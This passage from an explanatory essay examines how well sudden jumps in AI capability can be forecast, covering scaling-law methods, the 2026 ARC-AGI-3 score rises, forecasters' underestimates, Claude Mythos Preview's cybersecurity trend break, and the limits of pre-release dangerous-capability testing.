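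For large models, an error of 0.1 in the loss can mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming test on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16 per cent of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A model with 325 billion weights would be 4.6 times the size of the largest LLaMA 2 model, but its predicted loss is only 0.15 lower. At this scale, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of two or three in model size and still count as a success. They had no larger model trained on the same text to check the forecast against.

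The larger models had learned all four tasks in the main test, so the results can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The predictions also extend only to models that use four times as much computation, which is not enough if a developer's next model uses ten times as much as the last. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which extended about 1,000 times ahead in computation, but on tasks where the smaller models were already improving.

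Nobody knows why fine-tuning a model helps predict a jump in the next one. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further training would have brought anyway, or it might bring out a skill the model already has but doesn't use. Only the second would resemble the hidden progress of Tolman and Honzik's rats, which had learned the maze before they had a reason to show it.

### Predicting one score from others

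A third method uses tests on which weak models do not score zero. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three weighted combinations of these scores captured about 97 per cent of the variation between models, and the first, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80 per cent. They used the three combinations to predict the score on another task:

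ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

Here p is the predicted score, S₁ to S₃ are the model's three ability measures, and the other letters are fitted constants. If the right-hand side rises in steps of 2 from −4 to 4, the score goes from 2 per cent to 12, 50, 88 and 98. Steady progress in ability therefore produces something close to a jump in the score.

Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks from Wei's collection of emergent abilities: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest LLaMA 2 model, and tested them on 30 trained with more. For arithmetic, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that level because too many of the 47 models were already nearly perfect. The curves often predicted where models would rise above chance, and were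 much more accurate than curves based on training computation.

They published their forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, a much better test than fitting old results. The forecasts held up well, even for a Llama model with 405 billion weights, trained with more than 400 times the computation of the main cutoff.

But the method can't by itself forecast 400 times ahead, because predicting the Llama model's score on word unscrambling requires its scores on the standard tests, which nobody has until the model exists. For an untrained model, forecasters must first predict its general ability from the planned computation. Within a family of similar models, ability rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of computation, but a new training method can break that relationship.

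More recent work shows that prediction depends heavily on keeping the training method the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments, but that models trained with similar amounts of computation differ widely after post-training, the refinements made after the main training. The paper therefore estimates the best score that models reach with a given amount of computation, rather than a typical score. The best score is probably more useful to someone worried about a dangerous ability.

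Forecasts based on loss have a similar weakness. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that models with nearly the same loss can perform quite differently. It also cites Lourie and colleagues (2025), who found that only a minority of the trends fitted to task scores extrapolate reliably. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes another approach, in which researchers forecast a difficult ability from simpler tasks that tend to improve with it. Emergent abilities were harder to predict this way than other abilities, but not impossible.

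### From under 1 per cent to 100 in eight months

Progress in 2026 gives some idea of how hard such forecasts are. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
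|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores are ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

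In September, the same model's score differed by 37 points between setups, while the new model in November gained less than 8 points on the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels without new training when its reasoning was preserved. A plot of the best score over time could therefore show a large jump even if no model had learned anything new.

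Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores to the setup, or "harness". This is a fair explanation of the gap, but it doesn't account for the whole rise since March, because the model also reached 62.7 per cent on the standard setup.

Even that rise may not mean that general ability jumped. On the scale in Ruan's equation, going from 1 to 70 per cent is a gain of 5.4 units, and going from 0.01 to 1 per cent is a gain of 4.6. Earlier models could have made almost as much progress unnoticed, because 0.01 and 1 per cent both look like failure. The comparison is only rough, because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how efficiently a model plays.

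### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared published forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
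| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

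However, a badly wrong forecast is not evidence of a jump. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024. He did not know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend continued. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as a small step, when on the scale that matters it is about as large as a rise from 10 to 20. Both mistakes would make steady, fast progress look like a series of surprises.

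One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 per cent. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6 per cent. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

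### A break in the trend for hacking

Combining many tests helps show whether progress itself has jumped, since a rapid rise on one test may only mean that its questions are about equally hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale and finds that the best ones improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the trend gives another 1.8 units over three years. According to the paper, slower growth in computation could lower this figure, and the trend may already have changed with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

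Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a similar index, built from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as a leap in hacking ability. The tests mostly measure how well a model exploits software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

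This is better evidence of a jump than any single score, although the size of the jump is uncertain. It doesn't show that progress has become permanently faster. A model can arrive seven months ahead of the trend and be followed by several months of small gains while the trend catches up. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. That is consistent with this pattern, but the release came too soon to show whether progress has permanently sped up.

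It is much less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

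Other assessments differ on whether Mythos Preview is a break from the trend. The AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes it as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that it fits the trend once you account for its larger size and the time since earlier models. But he also argues that the renewed ability to build larger models is a kind of break. If he is right, a forecaster could have anticipated the jump only by knowing how large a model Anthropic would train.

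The timing of releases can also make smooth progress look like a series of jumps. If a company's best internal model improves by 1 point a month and the company releases a model every six months, the public sees a 6-point jump at each release and no change in between. Each release may also bring new training data, methods and tools, so a jump between releases is not evidence that anything changed suddenly during training.

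### What tests before release can catch

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how OpenAI assessed those two models for biological threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Developers can use such tests to warn the public about a model they already have. The warning about Mythos Preview was useful because Anthropic first gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software. But the warning came after the jump, so it gave Anthropic itself no lead time.

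A test can also miss an ability that the released model will have. Some evaluators tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and found it about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but the version released in April was much stronger. On several of the tests used to compare the models, scores were also so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly show a difference. A test with a poor setup, as GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 results show, may also measure the model with a much worse memory than users will soon give it.

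A model that scores zero on a task may still be able to do it occasionally. If it fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times. Hu's method of making many more attempts would narrow the uncertainty, but it is practical only for short tasks. Running GPT-6 Astra once through ARC-AGI-3 on the standard setup cost about $26,000 at the model's highest reasoning level, so 1,000 runs would cost about $26 million.

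Developers could get some warning about the next model by fine-tuning the current one on a dangerous task, as Snell and colleagues did with harmless ones. They would first have to think of the task and collect examples of it. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may be less effective for AI agents, which have to combine many skills to finish a job.
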